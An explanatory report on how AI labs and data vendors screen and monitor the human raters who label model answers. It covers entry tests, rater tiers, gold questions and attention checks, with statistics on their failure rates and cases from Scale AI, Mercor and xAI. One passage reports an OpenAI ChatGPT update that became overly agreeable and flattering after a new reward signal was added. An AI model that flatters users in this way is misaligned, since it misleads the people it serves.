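# How AI labs and annotation vendors check the quality of human raters, and what the checks miss

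## Who rates model answers and what a quality check must find out

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on very large collections of writing. That first training does not establish which of several possible answers a person would want, so the companies that develop the models (labs) pay people, called raters, to compare model answers, score them, correct them or write better ones. Labs use the ratings to train and test models. Most raters work through a vendor, a company that recruits them, manages their work and sells the ratings to the lab.

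Ratings are hard to verify because a rater who is tired, lacks the expertise for the task or is secretly using a chatbot can submit ratings that look much like good ones. Vendors and labs therefore use entry tests, items with known answers, comparisons between raters, second readings and software that records activity. What these checks need to detect depends on how raters produce ratings and how those ratings can go wrong.

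### One label, from request to reward model

OpenAI's Project Lily is a good example of current rating work because its internal documents leaked. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the chatbot's replies. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) says that Anthropic confirmed it also uses human review, for users who switch the setting on, and that Google's Gemini carries a notice that people review some saved chats.

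Raters receive the lab's request as an instruction guide and a queue of tasks. On Lily, the rater picks a task from a dashboard and sees a real user's prompt, without the username but sometimes with a summary of what that user has asked before. She summarises what she believes the user wants, then rates and critiques a set of generated responses. The guides call for answers that show an understanding of the user's intent, help accurately and read as "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Answers are marked down for flattery or for pretending to be human. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), a summary of the 404 Media material, the chatbot may write that it found some information, but not that "as a chef" it likes something. Raters earned more than $50 an hour for work that one of them called "very rote".

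The vendor and reviewers, who check other raters' work, stand between a rater and the lab. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) includes interviews with three contractors on various OpenAI projects, two of whom worked for the vendor Mercor. Some of these projects have more than ten thousand contractors, some of whom are reviewers. OpenAI has also recruited people itself. At a 2024 event of its Forum, an online community, OpenAI told members who had signed up for training work that it would contact them when a project needed their expertise.

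Raters may know little about the rest of the chain. A Mercor worker using the pseudonym Katya describes her job in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means "their new job is teaching AI to replace them". Nobody told her whose model she was training. Her managers spoke only of "the client", and her finished work went to other people down the line for review.

OpenAI discloses little about the next step, but the standard version is well known, and Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, set it out formally. An item consists of a prompt x, two answers y₁ and y₂, and a preference label Z, which is 1 if the rater prefers the first answer and 0 if she prefers the second. From many such labels the lab trains a reward model, a second model that gives every answer a score r. The Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into a predicted probability that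 people prefer the first answer:

P(y₁ preferred) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. The lab then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A common alternative, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. With either method, each choice a rater makes is one of a great many and has only a small effect on the language model.

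### The work and the firms that sell it

Raters do more than choose between two answers. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) divide annotation into labelling (putting a thing into a category), evaluation (judging it by a rubric or by preference) and production (making new data). Work on model answers is mostly evaluation and production, and a single project may include both. On Katya's first project, several hundred people made up questions a user might ask, wrote the ideal answer to each, and then listed in detail the criteria that made it ideal. Each task took hours. On her second project, she scored real users' conversations with a chatbot for tone and for how well the chatbot had followed instructions.

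Such lists of criteria, or rubrics, have become important because few kinds of work can be tested automatically. A computer can check whether code runs, but no comparable test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so labs pay professionals to write down what a good one must contain. Rubrics can also record people's reasons for preferring an answer. *CoVal*, by Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), pairs contested prompts with criteria drawn from a crowd, so that one can inspect those reasons as well as the choices.

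Mercor received the most coverage of any vendor in late 2026. It began in 2023 as a recruitment platform that interviewed candidates by AI. In November 2026 it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), announced the funding in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, along with a network of "more than five million experts". Annualised revenue had passed $2 billion in June, according to a post by Foody cited in Riley (2026), *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation*. About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of the year came from companies that build foundation models, and its main clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The 91% figure comes from a financial document that The Information obtained and 茄子 (2026) relayed in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*.

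Its rivals include Surge AI, Scale AI and Handshake. Meta invested more than $14 billion in Scale AI in 2025, and Handshake, a recruiting firm, passed $1 billion in annualised revenue in April 2026. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) also lists Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1. Google has used raters employed through GlobalLogic, a Hitachi company, for Gemini and the AI summaries in its search results.

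Annotators used to be largely low-paid workers who tagged images. Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026) lists recent Mercor postings for a physicist specialising in general relativity and a physician who knows the Rwandan primary care system. Expert work like this is harder to check, because any supervisor can review tagged photographs but very few can tell whether a physician's judgments about Rwandan primary care are right.

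### Why an answer is harder to check than a photograph

An image usually has a correct label, though Harvey and colleagues cite work that traces some failures of image classifiers to loosely defined categories. A checker may also spot a mistake without knowing the correct label. For example, someone who cannot name the species of a tree can see that it is not a strawberry.

The first difficulty that Liu and colleagues identify is that different people may legitimately prefer different answers, so a label that differs from the expert's, or from everyone else's, does not prove a mistake. For example, a person might ask how to tell her parents that she is leaving university and get two competent replies, one warmer and the other more practical. Raters who read both with care will split, and nobody can show that any of them is wrong.

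Judging raters instead by whether their labels lead to better models is difficult because the effect of one rater's labels is hard to isolate. The lab pools them with labels from many other raters, often adds AI-generated data, trains on the mixture, and tests the resulting model on dozens of measures some time later. Large numbers of bad labels do damage a model, but Liu and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to assess one rater reliably from the test results.

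OpenAI's experience suggests that a lab has little prospect of tracing one contractor's effect on a model, because it can miss the effect of an entire reward signal. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes a ChatGPT update that turned out too agreeable. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it believes the update's changes together weakened the main signal that had been holding flattery in check. OpenAI's review before launch did not catch the problem.

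### A rater with an effort rate

If the finished model cannot reveal a bad rater, the check has to work on the labels. Liu and colleagues begin with a deliberately crude picture of how a rater produces them. On each item she judges with care with probability η (the Greek letter eta), and otherwise she flips a coin. Call η the effort rate. Let p be the share of people who, on careful reading, would prefer the first answer. The chance that her label favours the first answer is then

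P(Z = 1) = η·p + (1 − η)·½ = ½ + η·(p − ½)

At η = 1 the label is a fair draw from what careful people think. At η = 0 it carries no information.

Even this simple model shows how hard carelessness can be to detect. Suppose a rater has an effort rate of 0.8, so she ignores one item in five and flips a coin instead. On items where everyone would agree, half her coin flips match the expected answer, so she is wrong only 10% of the time. Where 90% of careful people prefer the first answer, she chooses it 82% of the time, and a checker who knew the 90% figure could notice the gap within about a hundred such items. Where only 55% prefer it, she chooses it 54% of the time, and the checker would need some 10,000 labels to detect the difference with ordinary statistical confidence. At 1,000 labels a week, which Liu and colleagues use as an illustrative output for one rater, collecting them would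 take ten weeks.

The formula makes two simplifying assumptions. The first is that a rater's effort rate is the same for every item, so a rater who is careful until lunch and careless afterwards looks the same as one who is moderately careless all day. The second is that the coin is fair, so its flips add noise but favour no answer, and they cancel out over many labels. Bad labels that consistently favour one kind of answer don't cancel out, and the more raters share that bias, the more it looks like a genuine preference.

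### Four ways to get a bad label

Lack of skill produces this kind of lean. For example, one of two answers about a drug dose may be better written but contain an error that only a pharmacist would catch. A conscientious lay rater reads both answers twice and picks the better-written one. Her effort rate, in the model's terms, is close to 1, but she would make the same mistake again next week, and so would other conscientious lay raters. These are correlated errors, mistakes that several raters share because their judgments have a common source.

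The model describes lack of effort most directly, though raters who take shortcuts seldom choose at random. A bored rater may prefer the longer answer, for example. Liu and colleagues name exhaustion as a cause, without assuming bad intentions, and expect unmonitored raters to drift towards labels that take less effort. One contractor who had rated for several AI companies told Cox about giving "zero attention to the results" and choosing at random, which would be an effort rate of 0.

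The same contractor also regularly picked the worst response on purpose. This is dishonesty, and the model doesn't cover it, because a rater who always reverses the careful judgment would have an effort rate of −1 in the formula. Other forms of dishonesty are less hostile and harder to detect. A rater may pass the work to a chatbot, and vendors have dismissed contractors working on OpenAI's models for doing so. A rater may also be using an account that belongs to someone with better credentials. The labels can then be consistent and even sensible, but the lab doesn't get the judgment of the particular qualified person it paid for.

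Honest disagreement is on the list only because it looks like the rest. The raters who disagreed about the letter to the parents all did the job properly, and if a check penalises the minority, raters learn to guess what others will choose. Harvey and colleagues, who focus more on the annotation process than on individual raters, identify five sources of trouble: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the identity of the annotator. Only error is clearly the rater's fault. Ambiguity often starts with the instructions. Tech Times UK reported that a Lily rater complained of guidelines that constantly changed and contradicted one another. Two raters who correctly follow different versions of a rule will disagree, and replacing either of them will not help.

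Each source calls for a different response: a more qualified rater, better pay or shorter shifts, an investigation, or no correction. A manager cannot determine which response is needed from a single quality score.

### What the public evidence is worth

Much of what outsiders know about commercial rating comes from leaks. For the Lily investigation, Cox saw instruction guides, Slack channels, real prompts and the rating system. Leaked guides are strong evidence of what a vendor or lab told raters to do, but much weaker evidence of what raters did. A prohibition shows that somebody was worried about a practice, but not how often it happened. Second-hand summaries need extra care. Tech Times UK reports that Lily does not grade accuracy beyond obvious mistakes, while the guide Cox quotes lists accurate help among the marks of an excellent response. Both may be true if the guide describes an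 ideal that raters are not asked to verify.

Anonymous interviews describe conduct that documents leave out. They are most convincing when the speaker admits something that reflects badly on them, as the contractor who chose the worst answers did. But Cox appealed for sources in the articles themselves, and people who answer such an appeal are not a random sample. Interviews with four contractors can show that something happens, but not how often.

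Vendors could supply rates of undetected misuse but mostly offer assurances. Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, but gave no figure for how much gets through. Foody describes Mercor's five million experts as "getting paid to train frontier AI models", but Human Resources Director, citing The New York Times, reports that Mercor pays a little over 30,000 contractors on a given day, more than $4 million in total. The pay figure is easier to believe than the headcount because the financial document has about two thirds of revenue going to contractors, and two thirds of $2 billion a year is roughly $3.7 million a day.

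Papers from labs and other model developers, where they exist, are more precise. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes how an earlier dataset in the same series used only raters who had passed a training course and preliminary assignments, and added manual reviews to the automated checks. That dataset was made for release, and developers disclose far less about the data behind their commercial models. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index that grades developers on disclosure, gives OpenAI 0 for explaining how it acquires data. The passage it quotes from OpenAI lists public internet data, data from third-party partners, and information from users, "human trainers" and researchers, but does not explain who the trainers are or how anyone checks their work. Academic studies do not fill the gap. Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten people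 with annotation experience, all in research roles.

In experiments on crowd platforms, researchers hire strangers online for short tasks. They can plant an error, so they know the right answer and can count how often a check catches the error. The other sources lack this information. However, results from people doing five-minute tasks for little pay may not apply to a physician with a contract, a background check and monitoring software on her laptop.

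## Entry tests, credentials and rater tiers

A vendor first checks quality when it decides whether to admit a rater, based on documents and at most a few hours of sample work. Later it decides whether to move her up to harder or better-paid work and whether to keep her.

### From application to first tasks

Outlier, a rating platform owned by Scale AI, has advertised steep requirements. When the journalist who writes the newsletter The Tynan Files applied for a writing job there, Outlier asked for at least a bachelor's degree in a writing-related field from a "Top 50 University", a CV, a cover letter, a LinkedIn profile and a grade average. It also required applicants to consent to screening of their background, talk to an interviewer briefly by video and pass a test. The journalist put the pay slightly above fast-food wages.

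The identity check ties an account to a real person. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* compares it to the checks banks run on their customers. The check can cover a phone number, address, identity document and tax number. It verifies who opened the account but not who uses it afterwards, which is why verified accounts have resale value.

Some vendors then interview applicants, and Mercor has used AI to do this. An interview can expose someone who claims a medical degree but cannot discuss a diagnosis. It reveals little about how carefully an applicant will judge the 400th pair of answers in a week.

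The subject test and the project training are often combined. *MENLO* (2025), a project on how native-like model answers sound in 47 languages, had vendor raters take a quiz on the guidelines, with true-or-false questions, multiple choice and sample ratings. They then took practice tests, which the researchers had labelled beforehand, in each rating category, such as fluency and tone. The pass mark was 80%, and raters who scored below it were retrained. The practice tests used English examples, so they could show whether a rater understood what "fluency" meant in the guidelines, but not whether she would notice an unnatural phrase in the language she was hired to judge.

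*D2VBench* (2026), a collection of everyday value dilemmas, set a higher bar. Raters needed a master's degree and at least 85 out of 100 on a closed-book theory test. After that they labelled practice items, and software compared their labels and reported how consistent they were. They could repeat this stage until they met the standard. The last hurdle was a closed-book exam of 50 items, on which a rater's labels had to match the experts' with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.75. Kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

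κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If there were only two labels, equally common, chance agreement would be 50%, and a rater would have to match the experts on 44 of the 50 items to reach a kappa of 0.75.

Other projects test applicants on a sample of the work instead of on theory. For *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, the research institute NASK had applicants score model answers from 1 to 5 on factual correctness, safety, fairness and language, and write a better answer when the model's were inadequate. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a study of whether AI agents leak private information, required much less. Raters from the crowd platform Prolific read the guidelines and saw one practice example before starting on six real items. The researchers relied on checking the work afterward.

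Reviewing a new rater's first real tasks can catch careless raters who passed the entry test. *Safe RLHF* (2023) required applicants to match the researchers' answer key on 90% of items. The vendor's quality team and then the researchers reviewed each batch from those who were admitted.

### How much luck a pass contains

Pass marks are less exact than they look. On a 50-question test with a pass mark of 80%, a candidate needs 40 correct answers. A candidate who would agree with the experts on 75% of all possible questions will still pass by luck about 26% of the time, and one who would agree on 85% will fail about 12% of the time.

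Retakes make this worse. If the 75% candidate can take three different versions of the test and learns nothing in between, she has a 60% chance of passing at least once. Retraining like *MENLO*'s is meant to raise a rater's true rate, but another attempt improves her odds of passing even if the training didn't help. A longer test would separate the two candidates better, but the vendor would have to pay more for it or applicants would have to spend more unpaid time on it.

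### How labs said they chose their raters

OpenAI gave one of the first detailed accounts of rater screening, for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. It hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI or the freelance site Upwork. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts, and OpenAI's researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own. They aimed for 75% agreement on both and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written replies. They also asked candidates to name the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The cutoffs were not strict, and the researchers used their judgment to make the final choice.

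Meta screened candidates with four tests, described in *Llama 2* (2023). The first took 50 minutes and covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. Candidates needed 90% on the first part to continue, and an average score of 4 on the other two to pass. The second test had 42 questions on sensitive topics and ranking answers, along with two writing samples. Candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers and score 4 out of 5 for the writing. The third measured how closely they shared Meta's idea of quality, and they had to match the team's preferences on more than 26 questions. In the fourth, they chose at least six of 18 prompts and wrote responses to them.

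Meta says the tests selected people for its "different data collection tasks". *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers have disclosed about six model families, interprets them as tests only for people who wrote example answers. If that is right, nobody outside Meta knows what tests the people who supplied about 1.4 million comparisons had to pass.

Both companies selected raters who agreed with their own staff. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that, in its 2022 work on the same training method, it "did not filter workers based on agreement" and banned only a few whose work was very poor. Anthropic picked people mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. It hoped that a large and varied dataset would be as good value as a smaller one with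 stricter checks.

Whether a lab should test candidates for agreement with its researchers depends on what it wants the labels for. If OpenAI needs 40 people to apply its policy on sensitive speech, a candidate who disagrees with the researchers is a worse rater for that job. If a lab wants to learn what people in general find helpful, the same test excludes some of the people whose views it wants to measure. The remaining raters will agree with one another more, so a later check based on agreement will make them look more reliable.

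Labs have since published much less about how they select raters. According to *Decoding Alignment*, OpenAI's documents from GPT-4 onwards add nothing about selection, and Meta's later Llama reports don't mention it either. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 state that data work platforms are responsible for engaging and managing the workers, so outsiders would have to get most details about entry tests from those vendors.

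NVIDIA has disclosed more about the raters for its public HelpSteer datasets. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Scale AI recruited raters for general, science and coding tasks, and Translated recruited them for tasks in other languages. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part. Science raters needed a relevant degree, coding raters needed experience as software engineers, and multilingual raters had to be fluent in the language.

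NVIDIA partly credits strict recruitment for the high agreement between these raters (kappa was above 0.8 in every subset). But three to five people rated each item, and NVIDIA kept only the three labels that agreed most and discarded items on which even those three were far apart. This filtering would have raised agreement no matter who did the rating, so the kappa is weak evidence that the entry requirements worked.

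### What tiers reward

A rater's tier determines what work she gets, what she is paid and whether she can review other raters' work. A credential can place her in a higher tier from the start, as with NVIDIA's science and coding pools. Otherwise she has to earn it through her record. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for short online tasks, gives a "Masters" badge to workers who have done well for many customers. Anthropic mainly hired Masters for its 2022 project and looked for the most prolific among them. Output is easy to count, but selecting for it favours people who work fast over those who stop to check details such as a drug dose.

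Promoting raters for a clean record also rewards luck. Suppose 1,000 raters each get one item in ten wrong on average, and a vendor checks 20 items from each and promotes everyone with no errors. About 120 raters will be promoted, even though they are no better than the other 880.

A wrongly promoted rater can do more damage in the higher tier. At Remotasks, another platform owned by Scale, queue managers reviewed and approved other raters' tasks. A queue manager who misreads a guideline will reject correct work and approve work that repeats her mistake. The raters below her will soon learn to make the same mistake, and their shared errors will look like consistency to the vendor.

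xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, re-sorted a whole workforce in a single day. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*, which relays reporting by Business Insider, describes a team of about 1,500 raters, whom xAI calls AI tutors. On a Thursday night in September 2025 the company asked them to take tests in areas such as coding, finance and medicine, with a deadline the next morning. On Friday night it dismissed at least 500 people. xAI had said it would expand its specialist team tenfold, and its email to the dismissed raters explained that it no longer needed most generalists. Advertised pay for tutors ranged from $45 to $100 an hour.

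The email gave a change of strategy as the reason, so the dismissals are poor evidence that those 500 people rated badly. The tests may have been a sensible way to find out who knew medicine, but xAI could better judge how carefully people worked from the ratings they had already been producing for weeks or months.

The highly qualified people in a vendor's pool may not be the ones who do the rating. casilli.fr's *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership* cites a year-long investigation by the Kenyan outlet Africa Uncensored, which found that thousands of highly qualified "AI tutors" sat idle for months while others did the work for minimal wages. The blog is fiercely critical of Scale and says the recruitment was for show, to impress investors. Whatever the motive, a lab that asks only about the qualifications of a vendor's pool would not learn who rated its data.

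### The Bulba Experts case

Scale AI's Bulba Experts programme is a well-documented case of entry checks failing at a large vendor. Scale ran it to train Google's chatbot, then called Bard and now Gemini, and was supposed to staff it with experts in the relevant fields. In June 2025 the business magazine Inc. published an account based on internal documents and interviews with former workers. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, on the news site Futurism, recounts Inc.'s report.

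According to the documents, raters flooded the programme with spam between March 2023 and April 2024, which included gibberish, incorrect information and reasoning written by a chatbot. Clients wanted people with certain degrees, but a former queue manager told Inc. that there were "no verification checks" and no background checks. ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) quotes another former worker from the Inc. article as saying that Scale "had no authentication at the beginning". The queue manager also recalled that the team that assigned raters once sent over 800 spammers, who spammed every task.

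Scale paid many of these people for nonsense because it had too few staff to track them down. Some of those it caught disguised their location and came back. Dismissal deters people only if rejoining is difficult, and a platform that doesn't verify newcomers can't recognise someone it has already removed.

Scale's countermeasures were blunt. It advised supervisors to run entries through ZeroGPT, a program that tries to detect AI-written text. In memos and guidelines, it also called for turning away or removing raters from particular countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela.

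A Scale spokesman, Joe Osborne, told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies. He said the documents showed that Scale had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". That could be true even if everything the former workers said about hiring is true, because they were mostly describing who was hired and he was describing checks on the finished work. But hiring affects what those checks need to catch. Any reviewer can reject gibberish, but a reviewer who doesn't know chemistry will miss a fluent, incorrect chemistry answer from someone without the required degree. The queue manager also said there were not enough reviewers of any kind.

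The figure of 800 is one person's recollection, and people who have left a company may want to make it look bad. The memos are stronger evidence, since managers don't usually ban whole countries over a minor problem. Osborne gave no figure for how much spam Scale intercepted, so the statement doesn't show how much reached Google.

### Removing the wrong people

Scale also made the opposite mistake of banning contractors it should have kept, and one of its spreadsheets listed nearly 1,000 of them. The spreadsheet came to light in 2025, when Business Insider found that Scale was running projects for major clients in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes a review of 85 documents with thousands of pages.

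Scale's own record of the error is better evidence than a complaint from a dismissed worker. Calculating an error rate would require knowing how many people Scale banned in total. The true number of mistakes is probably higher, because the list could include only those that somebody had noticed.

Even an accurate method of detecting spammers is likely to cause wrongful bans when most raters are honest. Suppose 500 of a vendor's 10,000 raters are spammers, and its method catches 90% of spammers and wrongly flags 2% of honest raters. If the vendor bans everyone flagged, it removes 450 spammers, misses 50, and also removes 190 honest raters, so about 30% of its bans are wrong.

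Whether a vendor catches mistaken flags depends on how it reviews flagged raters before banning them. *PrivacyAlign* used a language model to score how specific each rater's written explanations were. The researchers then checked by hand everyone whose explanations the model had often flagged, removed only those whose work they confirmed was poor, and discarded all of their labels. Discarding every label makes sense if a rater was careless throughout, but it makes a wrong removal more harmful, since the study would also lose the good labels of a careful rater who writes vague explanations.

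Appeals can also correct mistakes. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Translated has documented procedures for raters to contest bad reviews, low ratings and disciplinary decisions. The paper's description of Scale mentions support staff, an anonymous hotline and specialists for pay disputes, but no procedure for contesting a removal. In *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours*, Bitter (2026) reports that contractors training AI for the two companies described their dismissals as opaque.

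Country bans give honest raters the least chance, because good work cannot exempt them. Remotasks shut out workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan in March 2024, as Jon Gold reported, citing an article in Rest of World. NVIDIA's data suggest that such bans can exclude many competent raters. Egypt was on the list in the Bulba memos. Yet when Scale recruited coding raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, on a project that began in August 2024, 15.4% of them were in Egypt, more than in any country except the United States and India. After NVIDIA's filtering, the coding subset had a kappa of 0.897, marginally the highest of the four subsets.

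### Why an early pass predicts little

Even a well-designed entry test measures how well a rater works when she knows she is being tested. Her effort rate η is probably close to 1 then, because she wants the job. Suppose she agrees with the experts on 90% of two-way choices when she is careful, and so scores about 90% on the test. If her effort rate later falls to 0.75, she guesses at random on a quarter of her items and still agrees with the experts 80% of the time, which would meet *MENLO*'s pass mark. At an effort rate of 0.5, her agreement falls to 70%. She still has the same degree and certificate, and she could pass the test again if she knew it was coming.

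The work can also change. A rater who passed an exam on one version of the guidelines may be applying a later version within months.

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* (2024) provides some evidence of how raters perform after they have passed selection. Scale supplied about 1,000 raters in the United States, and their first labels for helpfulness agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.465. Kappa rose to 0.706 after Scale reviewed the labels and dropped those from raters it considered "untrusted" or who often disagreed with the rest. Part of that rise was automatic, because the project also kept only the three most similar labels for each item. Still, Scale and the researchers together excluded about half of all the labels, which suggests that selection had not been enough to ensure reliable labels.

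In the follow-up project, *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had one group write feedback on model answers and another edit the answers to follow it. At first, many of the admitted editors ignored the feedback and changed whatever they thought needed changing. The researchers assembled 3,274 answers that had both a bad edit of this kind and a good one from a later attempt. Of these, 669 were in science subjects, where the entry requirements were stricter. The bad edits shortened answers by 122 characters on average, while the good ones lengthened them by 33. Wang and colleagues suspect this was partly because deleting a passage takes less effort than writing one.

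## Gold questions and attention checks

After a rater passes the entry test, vendors check her work with gold questions, which are items with known answers. They mix these into her queue without identifying them and compare her labels with the answer key. Vendors also call them test questions, control tasks, benchmarks or evaluation tasks. An attention check tests only whether the rater is reading, usually by telling her which option to pick.

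The most detailed public information on how vendors run these checks is in their customer documentation. It gives default settings and recommendations, often meant for image labelling or simple text classification.

### Where the answer key comes from

A gold question usually starts as an ordinary item. In Scale AI's *Production Workflow*, the customer audits a first batch of finished tasks, corrects the labels, and turns some of the tasks into tests. iMerit's *Benchmarks* describes a similar method, in which the software puts blank copies of verified tasks into raters' queues. Scale AI recommends at least 5 training tasks, which raters must pass before they join a project, and at least 30 evaluation tasks, which serve as gold questions during the work. It advises customers to make the evaluation tasks harder than the training tasks.

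Auditing takes up experts' time, so some software can build the answer key from raters' answers. Labelbox's *Benchmark* explains how to convert labels into gold answers in bulk, including labels selected by comparing several raters' answers. *Quality Control Features*, the manual for the open-source annotation tool Potato, describes how items can become gold questions automatically. In its example, this happens once at least three raters have answered an item and all of them agree.

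This is safe only if raters make their mistakes independently. Suppose three raters each get 10% of two-way choices wrong. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 73% of items and all three are wrong on 0.1%, so about one promoted item in 730 has a wrong key. If they make exactly the same errors, one promoted item in ten has a wrong key. If three lay raters missed the same wrong drug dose, a pharmacist who later labelled that item correctly would lose points. Potato excludes automatic labelling tools from the count because tools that rely on the same reference database share its mistakes, but it still counts people who share a misconception.

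Raters can help expose errors in the answer key. Appen's *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow* describes a screen that shows customers how often raters missed each question and how often they contested it as unfair. If the customer corrects or disables a question, the software rescores everyone who got it wrong, and raters who had failed because of it can return to work. According to its *Test Question Best Practices*, Appen automatically pauses a job if too many raters miss and contest the questions. These safeguards work best when most raters know the correct answer, because hardly anyone will contest a mistake in the key that most raters also make.

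Customers can also look at the scores for the whole set. Scale AI's *Rapid Quality* says that in a healthy set, the average accuracy for each question forms a bell curve centred on 70–80%. Having many questions with average accuracy below about 40% suggests the instructions need work. A curve centred on 90% may mean the instructions are clear or the questions are too easy, and Scale AI tells customers to compare it with their audits to find out which.

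### Keeping the questions hidden

Appen says gold questions should be indistinguishable from the rest of the data, because a rater who can recognise them can save her effort for them. It also recommends having roughly the same number of gold questions for each possible answer. If the first of two answers were correct in 16 of 20 gold questions, a rater who always clicked the first one would score 80% without reading anything, compared with 50% if the answers were balanced. Even with balanced answers, a rater who always picks the longer one can still score well if the longer answer is usually the better one in the gold set.

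Recommended rates of gold questions vary widely. Labelbox makes the first five items in a rater's queue gold questions and gives each later item a 10% chance of being one. Potato uses one in 20 as an example. Toloka, a crowd-work platform, said in 2023 that a 30% share was good and anything less was low. A higher share measures raters better but costs more, because the customer pays for answers it already has. If raters are paid the same for every item, a 30% share raises the cost of each new label by 43%, compared with 11% for a 10% share.

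The customer also needs enough gold questions. Appen recommends 50 to 100 per job and shows each one to a rater only once. Appen's *Guide To: Test Question Settings* gives the default as one per page and notes that a rater who has used them all can't continue. If a job has 100 gold questions and ten items to a page, a rater who answers ten gold questions in the opening quiz could produce 810 new labels before she had to stop. At 1,000 labels a week, she would run out within a week. Appen's newer software lets customers allow her to continue after that point, but without gold questions to check her labels.

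Customers also have to choose between teaching raters and keeping the test secret. By default, Appen shows a rater the correct answer and the reason for it. This helps her learn, but it also reveals that the item was a test, and she can tell other raters. If the customer hides the answer, the question stays secret but the rater doesn't learn what she did wrong. By default, Potato scores test questions without telling the rater. Scale AI recommends creating new evaluation tasks every week so that raters don't learn to recognise them, and replacing any that test an old version of the rules.

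### What happens to a rater who misses them

Gold questions don't improve the data unless the customer acts on the results, as Toloka's *Improve data labeling quality with automated control tasks* points out. The usual action is to remove the rater. Scale AI says it automatically takes raters off a project when they fall below the quality threshold. Appen does the same and disregards all of the rater's answers. Its *Quality Management* says Appen replaces those answers with work from raters who stayed above the threshold. Potato's example settings are milder. After ten gold questions, the software gives the administrator a list of raters who scored below 70%.

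In an example removal rule from Toloka's documentation, the software first scores a rater after seven gold questions and from then on uses her ten most recent answers. If fewer than 75% are correct, it bans her from the project for ten days.

The rule is good at catching careless raters, but it also bans many good ones because it repeatedly uses samples of only ten answers. A rater needs eight correct out of ten to stay above 75%. One who gets 90% of gold questions right in the long run will fall short in 7% of such samples. Over 50 gold questions, she faces at least five separate samples, so she has at least a 30% chance of a ban. A rater who gets 75% right has at most a 4% chance of passing all five. The ban lasts ten days, which at least limits the damage to good raters.

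### Attention checks

A sample attention check in Potato's manual tells the rater to select "Positive" to show that she is reading carefully. A sample gold question in the same manual asks her to label a comment that the food was okay but nothing special, which an expert has labelled neutral. Anyone who reads the attention check can pass it, but the gold question also requires the rater to judge the comment as the guidelines intend. A conscientious rater who knows no pharmacology can pass every attention check on a pharmacology project. A chatbot can pass them too, so a pass doesn't show that a person did the work.

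The sample settings insert an attention check every ten items, warn a rater after two failures and block her after five. The software can also fail any answer given in under three seconds. If each check has two options, a rater who always guesses at random will be blocked after about ten checks, or 100 items, which is fast enough for most purposes.

A fixed limit on failed checks causes problems on long projects because failures add up and never expire. A rater with an effort rate η of 0.95 fails about one check in 40. If the stock of checks is large enough, she will reach her fifth failure after about 200 checks, or 2,000 items. At 1,000 labels a week, she would be removed after two weeks. A limit that suits a short academic study would eventually remove nearly everyone from a vendor's long-running project.

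### What a pass proves

Gold scores translate directly into effort rates when a question has two options and every careful rater would give the same answer. The rater is right whenever she is careful, and right half the time when she flips a coin:

accuracy = η + (1 − η)·½ = (1 + η)/2

A pass mark of 80% therefore corresponds to an effort rate of 0.6, Toloka's 75% to 0.5, and Potato's 70% to 0.4. On two-way choices, a rater who ignored half of her items would pass at Toloka's mark, and one who ignored 60% would pass at Potato's. Guesses are right less often when there are more options, so with four equally likely options a rater needs an effort rate of about 0.67 to reach 75%.

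Luck affects the result too, as it does with entry tests. The table shows each rater's chance of reaching an 80% pass mark on tests of three lengths.

| Effort rate η | Expected score | At least 16 of 20 | At least 80 of 100 | At least 800 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.6% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 41% | 15% | under 0.1% |
| 0.65 | 82.5% | 74% | 79% | 98% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 96% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
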